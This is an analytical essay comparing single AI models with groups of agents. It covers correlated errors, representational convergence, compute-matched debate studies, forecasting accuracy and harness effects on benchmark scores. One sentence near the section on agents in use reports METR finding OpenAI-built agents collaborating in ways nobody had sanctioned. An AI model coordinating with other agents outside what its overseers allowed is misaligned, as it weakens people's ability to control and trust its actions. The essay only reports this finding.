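Part of the trend towards similar mistakes could come from errors in the tests' answer keys. Suppose the key to a 1,000-question test is wrong on 30 questions. Two excellent models both answer those 30 correctly and are marked wrong. On the other 970 questions, each model makes 50 errors independently of the other, so they both err on only two or three of the same questions. An analyst would then find about 33 questions that both models got "wrong" and see the same answer on about 31 of them, an agreement of roughly 95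 per cent, even though the models' real errors are independent. As models improve, errors in the key account for a larger share of their recorded errors.

Hard questions have a milder version of the same effect. As models improve, a growing share of their errors may come from questions with one tempting wrong answer, which many people would also choose. Shared errors on these questions are weaker evidence that the models have common origins, though they still make a vote among the models fail. Comparing the models' errors with those of human experts on the same questions, using a corrected answer key, would distinguish overlap due to tempting answers from overlap due to common origins.

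Open-ended requests have no answer key. Jiang and colleagues collected 26,000 real ones for *Artificial Hivemind*. In one example, they asked 25 models for a metaphor about time and took 50 answers from each. The 1,250 answers formed two main groups, the larger made up of versions of "time is a river" and the smaller comparing time to a weaver.

Neither metaphor is an error, and a group of people might also produce many river metaphors. The result still matters to anyone who hopes a group of models will search more widely than one. The models used random variation and came from different families, yet they explored little more of the available space than one or two of them would have. Singer and Garzino Demo's proposal for diverse groups needs agents that start in different places, and buying models from several developers evidently doesn't guarantee that.

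Similar style may also make models' abilities look more alike than they are. Most developers train their models to give answers that human raters like, and raters at different companies probably like much the same things. Two models could use the same river metaphor and still know very different amounts about chemistry. Despite their problems, the correlated errors on factual tests are therefore stronger evidence than the matching metaphors that models share knowledge and gaps.

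### Whether models converge on the same internal picture

Some researchers suspect that models are alike internally as well as in their answers. A model turns each sentence or image into a long list of numbers, called a representation, and gives similar things similar numbers. In 2024 Huh, Cheung and colleagues argued in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* that different models' representations are growing more alike as the models improve. The name refers to Plato's idea of a reality behind appearances. A photograph of a bridge and the word "bridge" both result from actual bridges, so a model trained only on images and one trained only on text could end up with similar representations.

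Researchers compared how pairs of models arranged the same collection of items, such as pictures with their captions. For each item, they listed the items that each model placed closest to it and calculated how much the two lists overlapped. Vision models that performed well on many tasks had more similar arrangements than weak ones did. Better language models also matched vision models more closely, although the language models were trained without pictures.

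Huh and colleagues gave three reasons to expect models to become more alike. Fewer arrangements work for a model that has to handle more tasks, a larger model is more likely to find one of them, and training favours simple solutions. If this is right, laboratories that never communicated and used different data would still end up with similar models, and diversity would decline as a side effect of progress.

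The overlap between language and vision models was small, at about 0.16 on a scale where 1 means identical neighbours. Huh and colleagues left open whether this was strong agreement obscured by noise or weak agreement with most of the difference unexplained. They also acknowledged that pictures and text carry partly different information, that researchers may be steering all models towards human thinking, and that systems built for one narrow purpose may face no pressure to converge.

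The overlap also depends on the size of the collection. Suppose two models agree on how to sort items into 100 groups of 11, such as 11 bridges and 11 spoons, but on nothing finer. Each item's ten nearest neighbours are the other ten members of its group, so the overlap is perfect. If every group were 100 times larger, each model would pick ten neighbours from 1,099 candidates in its own way, and the overlap would fall to about 1 per cent, although neither model had changed. High overlap on a small collection may therefore show only that both models distinguish bridges from spoons.

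Later work has supported parts of the hypothesis. In *Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings* (2025), Jha and colleagues converted one text model's representations into another's without any matched examples. That would be impossible if the two sets of representations had no structure in common. The models had different architectures and training data, but all of them had learned from human writing, so the experiment can't separate the influence of reality from the influence of what people write about it.

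Gröger, Wen and Brbić were more critical in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2026). They showed that common similarity measures rise with network size even when there is no real relationship between the networks. To correct for this, they shuffled the items to measure how much similarity arises by chance, and counted only the excess. Most of the apparent convergence then disappeared on measures that compare the overall shape of two representations. Different models still placed the same items near each other, but not at the same distances.

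The remaining agreement between models is compatible with either few sources of capability or many. If it comes from common data, a developer with unusual data, perhaps a company with decades of private bridge inspections, could still build a model that detects different things. If it comes from the world itself, that company's model would become more like the others as it improved. Neither explanation shows whether the models make the same mistakes. For example, two document-reading models may both group a photograph of a cracked pier with other photographs of cracked piers, while one of them misreads the width as inches.

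## Whether groups of agents achieve more than the best single one

Because models make similar errors, a user gains only so much by asking several of them the same question and taking a vote. But groups of agents can also split a job into parts, check one another's work and pass on what they find. Experiments that compare such groups with a single agent give very different results, depending on how much computing power the single agent gets and whether the task can be divided.

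### What a fair test requires

A group costs more to run than one agent because every message requires another call to a model. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi (2026) points out in *PACE* that a developer could spend the same money on letting agents exchange messages, collecting more independent answers from one model, or letting one model think for longer. To show that working together is valuable, a group must beat the other two options.

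A 2025 study by Choi and colleagues compared debate among agents with a majority vote. On average across 14 combinations of model and benchmark, a single answer was right 67.0 per cent of the time. Five agents that debated their answers were right 71.5 per cent of the time, and a majority vote among the five agents' first answers, before they had read one another's, was right 74.7 per cent of the time. The debate took more computation than the vote and improved accuracy less.

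The vote used less computing power than the debate, so comparing the two is enough to rule out a benefit from the debate. But to show that a group does better, researchers need to compare it with a single-agent method that used at least as much computing power.

Giving both sides the same number of answers doesn't equalise the cost, since agents in a debate also have to read one another's messages. Suppose K agents answer in each of T rounds, and before each new round every agent reads the others' latest answers. Counted in tokens, the pieces of words that models read and write, the debate then costs as much as

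K × T + (T − 1) × K × (K − 1) × r

separate answers, where r is the share of an answer's tokens that the model writes itself, as opposed to the question it reads. With five agents, two rounds and r = 0.5, this comes to 10 + 10 = 20. A five-agent debate should therefore compete against a vote among 20 answers.

The single agent should also be the group's best member and have all the group's tools. Researchers shouldn't pick tasks because they divide easily, since a hundred agents can split up a hundred unrelated sums whatever their skills.

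To support the assembly picture, a group of different models would have to outperform the best single agent by combining their separate skills. If copies of one model outperformed it, that would show only that dividing the work helps. Most experiments so far have used copies or closely related models.

### Debate at equal cost

Sajjadi Mohammadabadi collected results from nine studies of groups of agents. On average, the groups did 4.2 percentage points worse than a vote over several answers or a single agent with a matched budget. Groups beat a single answer in 123 comparisons. When compared with a vote instead, they tied or lost in 53 of those and still won in the other 70.

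In *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning*, Tran and Kiela (2026) gave single agents and groups of agents the same number of reasoning tokens to answer questions that required linking several facts. Single agents matched or beat the groups in three model families. The researchers offer an explanation from information theory. If every agent starts with the same evidence, their messages can't add any information about the answer beyond what the evidence contains, and each hand-over may lose some.

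That argument assumes that a single agent uses all the relevant information in its text. Real models overlook some of it, and a second agent may notice what the first missed. Tran and Kiela therefore predicted that groups would catch up when a single agent uses its text poorly. The Decoder's *New Stanford study reveals when teaming up AI agents is worth the compute* reports that this happened when the researchers deliberately corrupted the text, and that structured groups did better than single agents when the corruption was heavy. Groups also helped weaker models more than strong ones.

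A calculation based on a model in *PACE* shows why debate might help weak agents and harm strong ones. Suppose that in each round a wrong agent has a 30 per cent chance of switching to the right answer, and a right agent has a 10 per cent chance of switching to a wrong one. If 60 per cent of the agents start out right, one round adds 0.4 × 0.3 = 12 points and removes 0.6 × 0.1 = 6, so accuracy rises to 66 per cent. If 80 per cent start out right, the round adds 6 points and removes 8, so accuracy falls to 78 per cent. Over repeated rounds, accuracy moves towards 0.3 ÷ (0.3 + 0.1) = 75 per cent from either side. In a real debate the chance of switching probably depends on how many others disagree, so this formula wouldn't give the exact threshold.

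Some matched comparisons favor groups. *Multi-Agent Reasoning Improves Compute Efficiency* (2026) found that debate beat repeated sampling from one agent by 1.3 points with comparable compute on MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning. On the same benchmark, Sajjadi Mohammadabadi found debate 1.5 points behind. Gaps this small could easily reverse with a different model or settings. In the first study, mixture-of-agents, in which later models read and combine the answers of earlier ones, gained 2.7 points. This method can use several different models, so some of its advantage may come from that variety rather than from models reading each other's answers.

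### Tasks that divide and tasks that do not

Exam questions leave little work to divide among agents. Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, tested agents on longer tasks that require using tools and reacting to the results. They compared single agents with four kinds of group, using nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. In the first kind, an orchestrator assigned and checked the work. In the second, the agents exchanged messages freely. The third combined these two approaches. In the fourth, the agents never communicated, and the system joined their outputs. The table gives average success rates in per cent for five of the six benchmarks.

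| Task | Single agent | Group with an orchestrator | Group with free exchange |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 34.9 | 63.1 | 60.9 |
| Web research | 31.8 | 31.9 | 34.7 |
| Office tasks | 62.9 | 62.1 | 66.4 |
| Software repair | 52.2 | 50.6 | 49.4 |
| Planning in the game Minecraft | 56.8 | 28.2 | 33.2 |

Orchestrated groups did 80.8 per cent better than the single agent at financial analysis, but all four kinds of group did 39 to 70 per cent worse at planning. The average effect across all six benchmarks was −0.3 per cent, but that figure depends on which benchmarks the researchers chose. The first version of the study used four, and a 2026 revision added software repair and command-line work. Groups gained almost nothing on either.

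The reason for the difference is visible in the agents' logs. To craft a stone wall in Minecraft, a single agent looked up the recipe, placed the stone and made the wall. A group assigned the recipe to one agent, the inventory to a second and the crafting to a third, although the recipe took an instant to find and every agent could already see the inventory. In the financial tasks, one agent could study news and regulation while others read company filings or assessed operations. A single agent worked through the sources one at a time and covered fewer.

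Most of the gain on the financial task required no coordination. Agents that never communicated still did 57 per cent better than the single agent, about 70 per cent of the improvement that the orchestrated groups achieved. The engineer with 2,000 inspection reports could expect a similar benefit from dividing them among several agents. She could expect less help with the repair schedule, because closing one bridge sends its traffic over the others and affects which of them can close next.

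*PACE* classifies this study's match in computing power as approximate. Both sides had the same overall limit, but the orchestrated groups averaged 27.7 turns and the single agents 7.2. If the extra turns used more computing power, the groups' losses in planning are more convincing, because they did worse with more resources, and their gains in finance are less convincing.

A stricter comparison found no clear advantage for groups. *At Equal Inference Cost, Multi-Agent Structure Does Not Beat a Single Frozen Agent* (2026) held the number of model calls equal and used an automated search to improve both a single agent and a group with separate roles. The single agent gained 9.7 points and the group gained 11.2, a difference that chance could easily produce. When the group received two to three times as much computing power, it and the single agent both scored 73.9 per cent.

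### Two figures that people often quote

Kim and colleagues also report that errors grew by a factor of up to 17.2 in groups whose agents worked without communicating, and by a factor of 4.4 in orchestrated groups. These figures are estimates, taken from the agents' logs, of how much extra work their coordination failures caused. The Decoder's *More AI agents isn't always better, new Google and MIT study finds* described the larger figure as errors compounding up to 17 times faster. Single agents already failed about half the time, so the groups can't have failed 17 times as often. Counted in failed tasks, the factor is only about 1.1 to 1.3.

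Kim and colleagues also suggest that extra agents stop helping once a single agent succeeds at more than about 45 per cent of a set of tasks. Their results fit this threshold loosely. Single agents completed 62.9 per cent of the office tasks, and free exchange still raised that figure. On the command-line tasks, where single agents were below the threshold at 34.4 per cent, adding an orchestrator lowered the rate to 27.8 per cent.

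The statistical support for the threshold is also weak. The finding that extra agents help less when the single agent is strong was no longer statistically significant once the researchers accounted for similarities among results from the same benchmark. They still call this saturation their most robust finding, but the term that stayed significant shows only that tasks that are easy for one agent are also easy for groups. The general idea is plausible because a strong agent leaves less room for improvement, but the 45 per cent threshold deserves little trust outside these six benchmarks.

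### How groups fail

A 2025 study by Cemri and colleagues sorted the failures of agent groups into 14 types under three headings: poor task specification, agents working at cross purposes, and missing or faulty checks. Imas and colleagues cite the study for the finding that groups fail on 41 to 87 per cent of tasks, and attribute this to misalignment between agents, lost context and broken verification. However, the range measures only how often groups fail. A single agent might fail many of the same tasks, and poor specification would hurt it too.

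Kim and colleagues' comparison of error types is more informative because it includes single agents. Single agents left out facts established earlier in the job at a rate of 15.8 to 25.2 per cent, compared with 8.3 per cent in groups with an orchestrator that checked and combined the work. Rounding and unit errors, which would ruin the engineer's crack widths, fell from 20.9 to 24.1 per cent in single agents to 18.3 per cent with an orchestrator. They rose to 26.4 per cent in groups that had an orchestrator but also let agents communicate freely with each other. Those groups also misread messages or clashed over who should do what at a rate of 12.4 per cent, compared with 1.8 per cent in groups with only an orchestrator.

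Large groups can also spend their effort on organising themselves. Tom's Hardware's *AI agent swarms unleashed in Minecraft to ‘build a thriving civilization’* describes an informal trial in which 50 agents had three hours to build a society. Four of them spent 11 minutes appointing a "sole fertilizer operator" for one piece of bone meal on one block of wheat. Nobody ran the same trial with one agent or with five, so we can't tell how much of this was due to the group's size.

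### Mixing different models

Evidence on mixed groups is scarcer. Kim and colleagues ran a pilot with 13 mixed groups on web research. With an orchestrator, the mixed groups scored 12.6 points lower on average than groups made up of the stronger model alone. With free exchange they scored 2.0 points higher, and the researchers attribute most of that gain to the stronger model. These groups mostly combined stronger and weaker models, and a model that is worse at everything has nothing to contribute, so the pilot provides little evidence about groups of models with different strengths.

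Researchers at NTT Research and Harvard found that groups of models with complementary strengths did better than groups of copies of the same model, according to destinationCRM's *How Many AI Agents Are Too Many?* They also found that beyond a certain size, groups tended to split into camps that interpreted the same evidence differently. Beating a group of copies doesn't show that a mixed group would beat the best single model with the same computing power, because running copies is often a poor use of that power.

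Giving copies of an agent different information is an easy way to reduce the overlap in their errors. Cursor, a company that sells AI programming tools, gave one reviewing agent the full record of how another agent had worked, a second only the result, and a third only the surrounding code. None of them caught every mistake, but together they were more reliable.

### More agents or longer reasoning

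When a job can be divided, a developer still has to decide how many agents to use. Imas and colleagues take their estimate of the returns to larger groups from Toby Ord, a researcher at Oxford University. Understanding AI's *Why agent swarms could be the next “scaling law”* gives his exponent as 0.5 to 0.7 for groups of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, which means that ten times as many agents accomplish between 3.2 and 5 times as much. This is similar to economists' estimates for human teams. Imas and colleagues also cite Ord for a direct comparison in which adding agents brought roughly half the gain of letting one agent reason for longer.

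Tests of Claude Opus 5.5 by its developer, Anthropic, show a similar pattern. Going from one agent to ten produced the largest improvement. After two hours, 100 agents were far ahead of 10 or 30, but the smaller groups caught up when they had more time, so the extra agents mostly made the work faster.

Naam argues in *Can a Million AI Agents Create Superintelligence?* that adding agents generally brings diminishing returns. In the experiments he reviews, each tenfold increase in the number of agents improves results on hard problems by the same amount or less. He applies this to OpenAI's announcement that about 10,000 agents, working at once for 88 hours, had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous open question about the equations of fluid flow. The number of agents doesn't show how much each one contributed. Noam Brown, who works on groups of agents at OpenAI, said he wouldn't give the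 group even 10 per cent of the credit, and attributed most of the success to the strength of the underlying model. He thought 1,000 agents might have done nearly as well, but OpenAI hadn't paid for an experiment to test this.

Greater speed can still amount to greater capability. At Ord's exponents, 10,000 agents do the work of between 100 and about 630 perfectly efficient ones, so the 88-hour run would have taken a single agent between one and six years. This estimate uses a figure from a different model and may not hold for so large a group. But few developers would leave an agent running for six years, so in practice a group can deliver results that a single agent would not.

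Two other results suggest that groups sometimes do more than save time. Understanding AI describes a September 2026 paper from Microsoft Research and the University of California, Berkeley, in which groups outscored single agents on certain benchmarks even when the single agents had plenty of time and resources. On one task, only the group finished. Groups helped most on long tasks where agents could check their progress.

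*WybeCoder* (2026) tests agents on this kind of work, writing programs together with proofs that they are correct. One of its systems splits a proof into smaller goals and lets its parts share what they have established. The paper also measures when starting a second copy of a system becomes better than giving the first one more computing power. That point came at about 22 model calls for agents working in sequence and at around 1,200 for the system with shared results. A correct partial proof stays correct whichever agent uses it next, so much less is lost in handing it over than in handing over part of an essay or a plan.

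Training may also have limited how well groups perform. Brown said that earlier reasoning models had learned to work alone, and that messages from other agents disrupted their reasoning. OpenAI now trains some models alongside other agents and gives them tools for sending messages. The models in Kim and colleagues' study all date from 2025 or earlier, so newer ones may lose less at each hand-over. But Ord's and Anthropic's figures, which are for 2026 models, still show quickly diminishing returns.

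### Information that only the group holds

Some researchers try to measure directly whether a group has anything that its members lack, which success rates don't show. Suppose one agent sees the result of a coin toss, another sees the result of a second toss, and the question is whether the two coins match. Either result alone leaves the chance of a match at one half, so neither agent knows anything about the answer, but the two results together determine it. This is called synergy. If both agents had seen the same toss, they would have had the same information, which is called redundancy. A method called partial information decomposition divides the information that several sources jointly provide about a target into synergy, redundancy, and the part that only one source provides.

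Riedl (2025), in *Emergent Coordination in Multi-Agent Language Models*, applied the method to groups of ten agents in a guessing game. *Claims of emergence in AI should be grounded in information decomposition* (2026) describes the set-up. The agents didn't know the group's size or each other's guesses, and learned only whether the group as a whole had guessed too high or too low. Some groups received plain instructions. In others, each agent had its own persona, or the agents were told to think about what the others might do.

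The groups with plain instructions had strong synergy over time, but their agents did little to align with one another. Neither synergy nor redundancy predicted success by itself. Groups did better when they had both, meaning that their agents pursued the same goal but behaved differently from one another. If there were no real effect, a result like this would occur 1.4 per cent of the time.

The measure can't show that agents collaborated. Riedl's agents never exchanged messages, and receiving the same feedback was enough to link their guesses. It also can't show that a group used its information, because the two coins together contain the answer even if the agents never compare them. Finally, it doesn't compare the group with a single agent, which could look at both coins and answer immediately.

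Sajjadi Mohammadabadi's own experiment shows that a group of agents can hold information and still fail badly to use it. In one task, called Hidden Profile, each agent received a different part of the evidence, so the group could in principle learn something none of its members knew. The debating agents scored lower than a control group whose messages had mismatched content, and lower than random guessing among the four options. In tasks of this type, the facts that every agent has usually favour a wrong answer, so agents that mostly discuss those facts can persuade each other to choose it.

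### Agents in use

Agents can be connected without achieving more together than the best one could alone. An agent counts as connected even if it uses a standard such as MCP or Agent2Agent only to look up a calendar entry. Tomašev and colleagues count a network as a patchwork AGI only if it routinely solves tasks that none of its members can solve alone. Similarly, when one agent hires another in a market, this shows that the offer was attractive, but not that the market did more than a single agent could have done for the same money.

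Large programming projects come closer to a real test. Lin's *Agent swarms and the new model economics* describes two at Cursor. In the first, a group of agents built a web browser from scratch that worked as a demonstration but "fell far short of polished software". Cursor then reorganised the system and had it rebuild SQLite, a widely used database program, in the programming language Rust.

*Cursor's agent swarm suggests cheaper models can handle most coding*, in The Decoder, reports that the agents had SQLite's 835-page manual but no source code, tests or internet access. Planning agents broke the job into smaller tasks, and worker agents wrote the code. Every version of the new system passed the whole test suite of millions of database queries, while the older system got stuck in conflicts between its agents' edits.

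Some versions used one model as both planner and worker, and others paired an expensive planner with a cheaper worker. Every version got a perfect score, so mixing models could save money here but could not improve the score. No version used a single agent working alone, and The Decoder's "solo" refers to one model in both roles. SQLite's source code is also public, so the models had probably seen it in training. The project shows that a well-run group can finish a very large job, but not that the group could do something its best member couldn't.

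Cursor's engineers also had to organize the group. They designed the roles, built a new version-control system to handle 1,000 changes a second, and added a neutral agent to settle conflicts. They had the agents record decisions in shared documents, because two planners would otherwise build the same thing in different places without knowing it. If one company has to do this much to keep its own agents from interfering with each other, agents from unrelated developers are unlikely to manage a job of this size through a messaging standard alone.

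Agents can organise themselves to some extent. METR reported in August 2026 that agents, all built by OpenAI, had collaborated in ways nobody had sanctioned. Agents from the same laboratory may have learned to cooperate there, so this is weak evidence of how readily agents from unconnected companies would work together.

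## How predictable overall capability has been

Cursor's agents got stuck when organised one way and finished the job when organised another. If results depend that much on how the parts connect, overall capability should be hard to forecast. This is what the assembly picture predicts, whereas the few-generalists picture predicts that overall capability should be easy to forecast.

People who call AI progress predictable may mean that the average over many tests rises steadily, that they can forecast a particular skill, or that a system does the same job equally well each time. Any of these can be true without the others. Suppose a model has a 60 per cent chance of getting each question right on a 500-question test, and the outcomes are independent. Its score will almost always fall between 55 and 65 per cent, but nobody can predict whether it will get question 12 right. Similarly, the average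 over many tests can rise steadily while particular skills change abruptly.

### The trend in the Epoch index

The best score on the Epoch Capabilities Index has risen in nearly a straight line since September 2024. Epoch AI estimates the rise at 14 points a year, compared with 6 points a year for models that don't reason at length before answering. In an earlier analysis, Epoch AI estimated that the rise sped up in April 2024, from about 8 points a year to about 15.

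Epoch AI also calculates a range that should contain the next record-setting model's score nine times out of ten. For 3 September 2026, the range is 162.0 to 170.8. Those 8.8 points equal nearly eight months of progress at 14 points a year, so the trend is predictable only to within several months. In data from 1 September, the record was still the 162.5 that Claude Fable 5 scored in June. That was nearly three points, or about ten weeks, behind the trend line but within the range.

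The line looks smooth partly because it follows record holders. A record can only rise, so a disappointing model never pulls the line down.

Extending a straight line also works only until the slope changes. A forecaster who extended the slower trend from September 2024 would have expected a record score of about 144 in June 2026, almost 19 points too low. The faster trend began with reasoning models, and there was no sign of it in the earlier scores.

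### Whether a point always means the same amount

According to Epoch AI, the index is linear, so in theory a rise from 100 to 110 should be as impressive as a rise from 140 to 150. Lewis (2026) argues in *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* that no existing measure of AI capability has this property. A rise of one degree Celsius is the same amount of warming at any temperature. But a pupil who scores 6 out of 10 on a mathematics test is probably better at mathematics than one who scores 4, and it doesn't follow that she is 50 per cent better.

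The distances between models' scores on the index depend on the S-shaped curve in its formula. Under this curve, a rise from 27 to 50 per cent on a typical benchmark counts half as much as a rise from 50 to 88 per cent. Other curves fit the data about as well and would space the models differently. Lewis considers this a fairly minor problem, because even replacing every model's score with its rank gives a similar picture.

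He is more worried that the tests change along with the models. Many of the benchmarks introduced since 2024 test mathematics, coding and multi-step reasoning, which are the strengths of reasoning models. They also separate models more sharply, with slopes about 1.5 times as steep on average as those of older benchmarks. Part of the apparent acceleration in 2024 could therefore come from the new tests.

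Epoch AI looked for the same acceleration in other measures, including METR's time horizons. A model's time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long the task takes a human, that the model completes 50% of the time. Their growth did speed up in 2024. Lewis replies that METR's collection combines a set of very short tasks with a set of longer ones, and that models were moving from the first set to the second at about that time. If the longer tasks separate models more sharply, steady progress would look like an acceleration there too. He describes the evidence for his explanation of the index as far from conclusive. Checking it properly would require giving a fixed set of tests to models from before and after 2024.

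Whether progress looks steady or explosive also depends on the scale. When Epoch AI launched the index, a gain of 5 points corresponded to roughly a doubling of the time horizon. At that rate, 14 points a year means 2.8 doublings, or about a sevenfold increase, so a straight line on the index becomes an exponential curve in time horizons. If time horizons measured capability linearly, the step from Claude Opus 4.5 (293 minutes) to Claude Opus 4.6 (719 minutes) would be larger than all previous progress in AI combined, which Lewis finds implausible.

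Despite his objection, a forecaster can still predict, for example, a record of 170 on the index by the end of the year and later check whether she was right. But she can't conclude that AI improved by equal amounts each year, or that it improved twice as fast after 2024 in any sense beyond test scores. Even the order of the top models is a little unstable, since Epoch AI recalculates every score when new results arrive. An earlier edition had Claude Fable 5 slightly below GPT-5.5 Pro, and the September edition has it slightly above.

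### Dated forecasts and what happened

The best way to check how predictable particular skills have been is to compare old forecasts with results. In a survey by the AI Digest, 421 people forecast the top scores on five benchmarks at the end of 2025. Epoch AI compared the median forecasts with the outcomes. On RE-Bench, one of the five, a score of 1 is the level of human experts.

| Benchmark | Score when the survey began | Median forecast | Outcome |
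|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning problems) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-Bench Verified (software repair) | 55.0% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity contests) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (simple computer tasks) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 2.0% | 40% | 40.7% |

The forecasts for machine learning and mathematics were almost exact, though some forecasters saw newer reference figures than others. The organisers updated the figures a few weeks after the survey opened, when OpenAI's o3 had raised the best FrontierMath score to 24 per cent. The forecast for software repair was too high, and the one for cybersecurity was 20 points too low. Epoch AI called the OSWorld forecast fairly close when the recorded outcome was 66.3 per cent, but later corrected the outcome to 72.6 per cent, which doubled the error.

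Some people underestimated scores on Cybench, a hacking benchmark, because they expected laboratories to avoid publishing high ones. Their mistake was partly about what companies would report, so a better understanding of the technology wouldn't have prevented it.

The forecasters underestimated AI revenue even though half of them expected machines to outperform people at every task by 2030. They expected OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI to reach $16 billion in combined annualised revenue, but the total was $30.4 billion. The gap was partly because the survey's starting figure for OpenAI was several months old. Test scores were evidently easier to forecast than revenue.

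A panel of experts made less accurate forecasts for a harder programming test. Between 20 November and 20 December 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute asked its panel to forecast the highest accuracy any model would reach on the hard problems of LiveCodeBench Pro. The median expert expected 14 per cent in 2026 and 33 per cent by the end of 2030. GPT-5.2 scored 33 per cent soon after the survey closed, according to the institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*.

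LiveCodeBench Pro changes its problems regularly, so later models may score lower on a different set. A reader of the institute's post pointed out that the set GPT-5.2 took had only 15 problems, so GPT-5.2 solved five, and a score of 14 per cent would have meant solving about two. If those 15 were a random sample of similar problems, five successes would be compatible with a true success rate from about 12 to 62 per cent. The panel's forecast for 2026 was too low by the rules of the question, because the year's best score can no longer be below 33 per cent. However, the best score on any set depends on luck as well as skill, so the result is weak evidence about how fast programming ability grew.

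The institute also found in 2025 that experts and superforecasters (people with strong forecasting records) had underestimated progress on three older benchmarks. Including Cybench and OSWorld, underestimates outnumber overestimates. But the benchmarks aren't a random sample of skills, because researchers tend to ask about tests that developers are working on. Skills that nobody is trying to improve may advance more slowly than forecasters expect without appearing in any survey.

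### Sudden abilities and long tasks

Some forecasts fail because models' scores on a task stay near zero for years and then rise quickly. In 2022 Jason Wei and colleagues described many such cases as emergent abilities, which are absent in smaller models and present in larger ones. In 2023 Rylan Schaeffer and colleagues replied that the scoring caused much of this suddenness. If a test gives no credit for a sum with one wrong digit, its scores can stay near zero even as models get more digits right each year.

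Both findings can be true, because a model can improve gradually at each step of a task and still go quickly from useless to useful for somebody who needs the whole task done. If the model has to get all 50 steps of a task right, its chance of success is its chance of getting one step right, raised to the 50th power. At 90 per cent a step, it completes the task 0.5 per cent of the time. This rises to 8 per cent of the time at 95 per cent a step, 36 per cent at 98, and 61 per cent at 99.

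People now disagree mostly about which of these to measure. The same arithmetic, first used for sums, is now applied to agents, and Lewis uses it to explain why METR's longer tasks might separate models more sharply than its short ones. It also explains why forecasting is hard even when progress is gradual. To predict success on the 50-step task, a forecaster has to know whether the model will get 98 or 99 per cent of steps right, and few benchmarks are that precise. The formula also fails for a model that notices and repairs its mistakes, because one wrong step no longer ruins the task.

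### One model, two harnesses

Forecasts can also go wrong when the software around a model changes. ARC-AGI-3 is a collection of unfamiliar puzzle games without instructions. The player has to discover the rules and the goal by acting, and the score depends on how few actions it needs compared with people.

*OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, by ARC Prize, reports the model's results in two harnesses. In the standard harness, the model carries forward only the notes it writes. The other harness, the Provider Adapter, keeps the model's hidden reasoning between requests and condenses long conversations. Astra's best scores were 62.7 per cent in the standard harness and 99.9 per cent in the Provider Adapter. Those two runs used different reasoning settings, so the table compares the harnesses at each setting.

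| Reasoning setting | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

Astra did better in the Provider Adapter with reasoning set to none than in the standard harness with reasoning at its maximum. The best Provider Adapter run also cost less, about $19,000 compared with $26,000.

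OpenAI had found a similar effect with an earlier model. *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (OpenAI, 2026) explains that the official harness discarded GPT-5.6 Sol's private reasoning after every action, so the model had to work out the game again each turn. The harness also dropped the oldest messages once the record grew too long. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and summarised old messages instead of deleting them, the score on the public games rose from 13.3 to 38.3 per cent. OpenAI had an interest in a higher score, but ARC Prize's tests of Astra support its explanation.

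A forecast based only on the model can miss a jump in score caused by a change of harness. Predicting next year's score from training compute assumes that testers will keep using the harness that produced the earlier scores. But a harness can change in an afternoon, long after training has finished, and the same weights then produce a different score. To be testable, a forecast has to name the harness as well as the benchmark and the date.

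Mixing harnesses can also make progress look faster than it was. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that a widely repeated comparison set Astra's 99.9 per cent beside GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8 per cent, although Sol's score came from the standard harness and Astra's did not. In the standard harness, Astra scored 62.7 per cent. That is still a very large rise for two models released about eight weeks apart, when the Epoch index's trend line rose by only about two points over the same period.

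ARC Prize was also surprised, because before launching the benchmark it had expected AI to keep needing more actions than people, even in games the AI could finish. In the Provider Adapter, Astra at its maximum setting used fewer actions than the median person on 96 per cent of levels.

These results support part of the assembly picture, since connecting the same model differently made a large difference. But no specialists were involved, only one general model connected to a memory that the model's own developer had designed. In a further trial, ARC Prize let Astra write and run programs, and it built its own tools for each game. For one maze game, it wrote separate programs for finding a path, fighting guards and predicting patrols. Because one general model produced the specialised parts it needed, this result fits the few-generalists picture at least as well as the assembly picture.

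### The same mistake or a different one each time

Even a correct forecast of a model's average score leaves open what will happen on a particular job. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, studied this by giving models the same question many times and dividing their errors into two parts. Bias is the mistake that remains when the answers are averaged, and variance is the scatter of the answers around that average. In the simplest version,

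error = bias² + variance

Suppose a crack is 2.0 millimetres wide. One document reader returns 2.6 every time, so its bias is 0.6, its variance is zero and its mean squared error is 0.36. Another returns 1.4 half the time and 2.6 the other half. Its average is correct, so its bias is zero, but its variance is 0.36 and its mean squared error is the same as the first reader's. Once an engineer has discovered the first reader's fault, she can correct it by subtracting 0.6 from each reading. Averaging nine independent readings from the second reader would cut its variance to 0.04, but averaging would not reduce the first reader's bias.

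Hägele and colleagues call the share of error due to variance "error-incoherence". It is 0 per cent for the first reader and 100 per cent for the second. They measured it for Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and the Qwen3 family, usually with at least 30 attempts at each question. The tests covered science, general knowledge, software repair and safety.

Longer work had more incoherent errors in every setting. Longer tasks are usually harder, so the researchers also compared attempts at the same question. Attempts longer than the median for that question had more incoherent errors, although accuracy was about the same. This doesn't quite prove that length is the cause. A short argument may reach only one or two of the possible answers, while a long one can make any of them look plausible.

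The effect of model size was less regular. In the Qwen3 family, larger models made fewer errors overall. As the models grew, the share of errors due to variance fell on easy questions but stayed level or rose on the hardest ones, though those results were noisy. The researchers also trained small models to imitate a program that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a mathematical function. As these models grew, their bias fell faster than their variance, so they seemed to learn the right objective before they learned to pursue it reliably.

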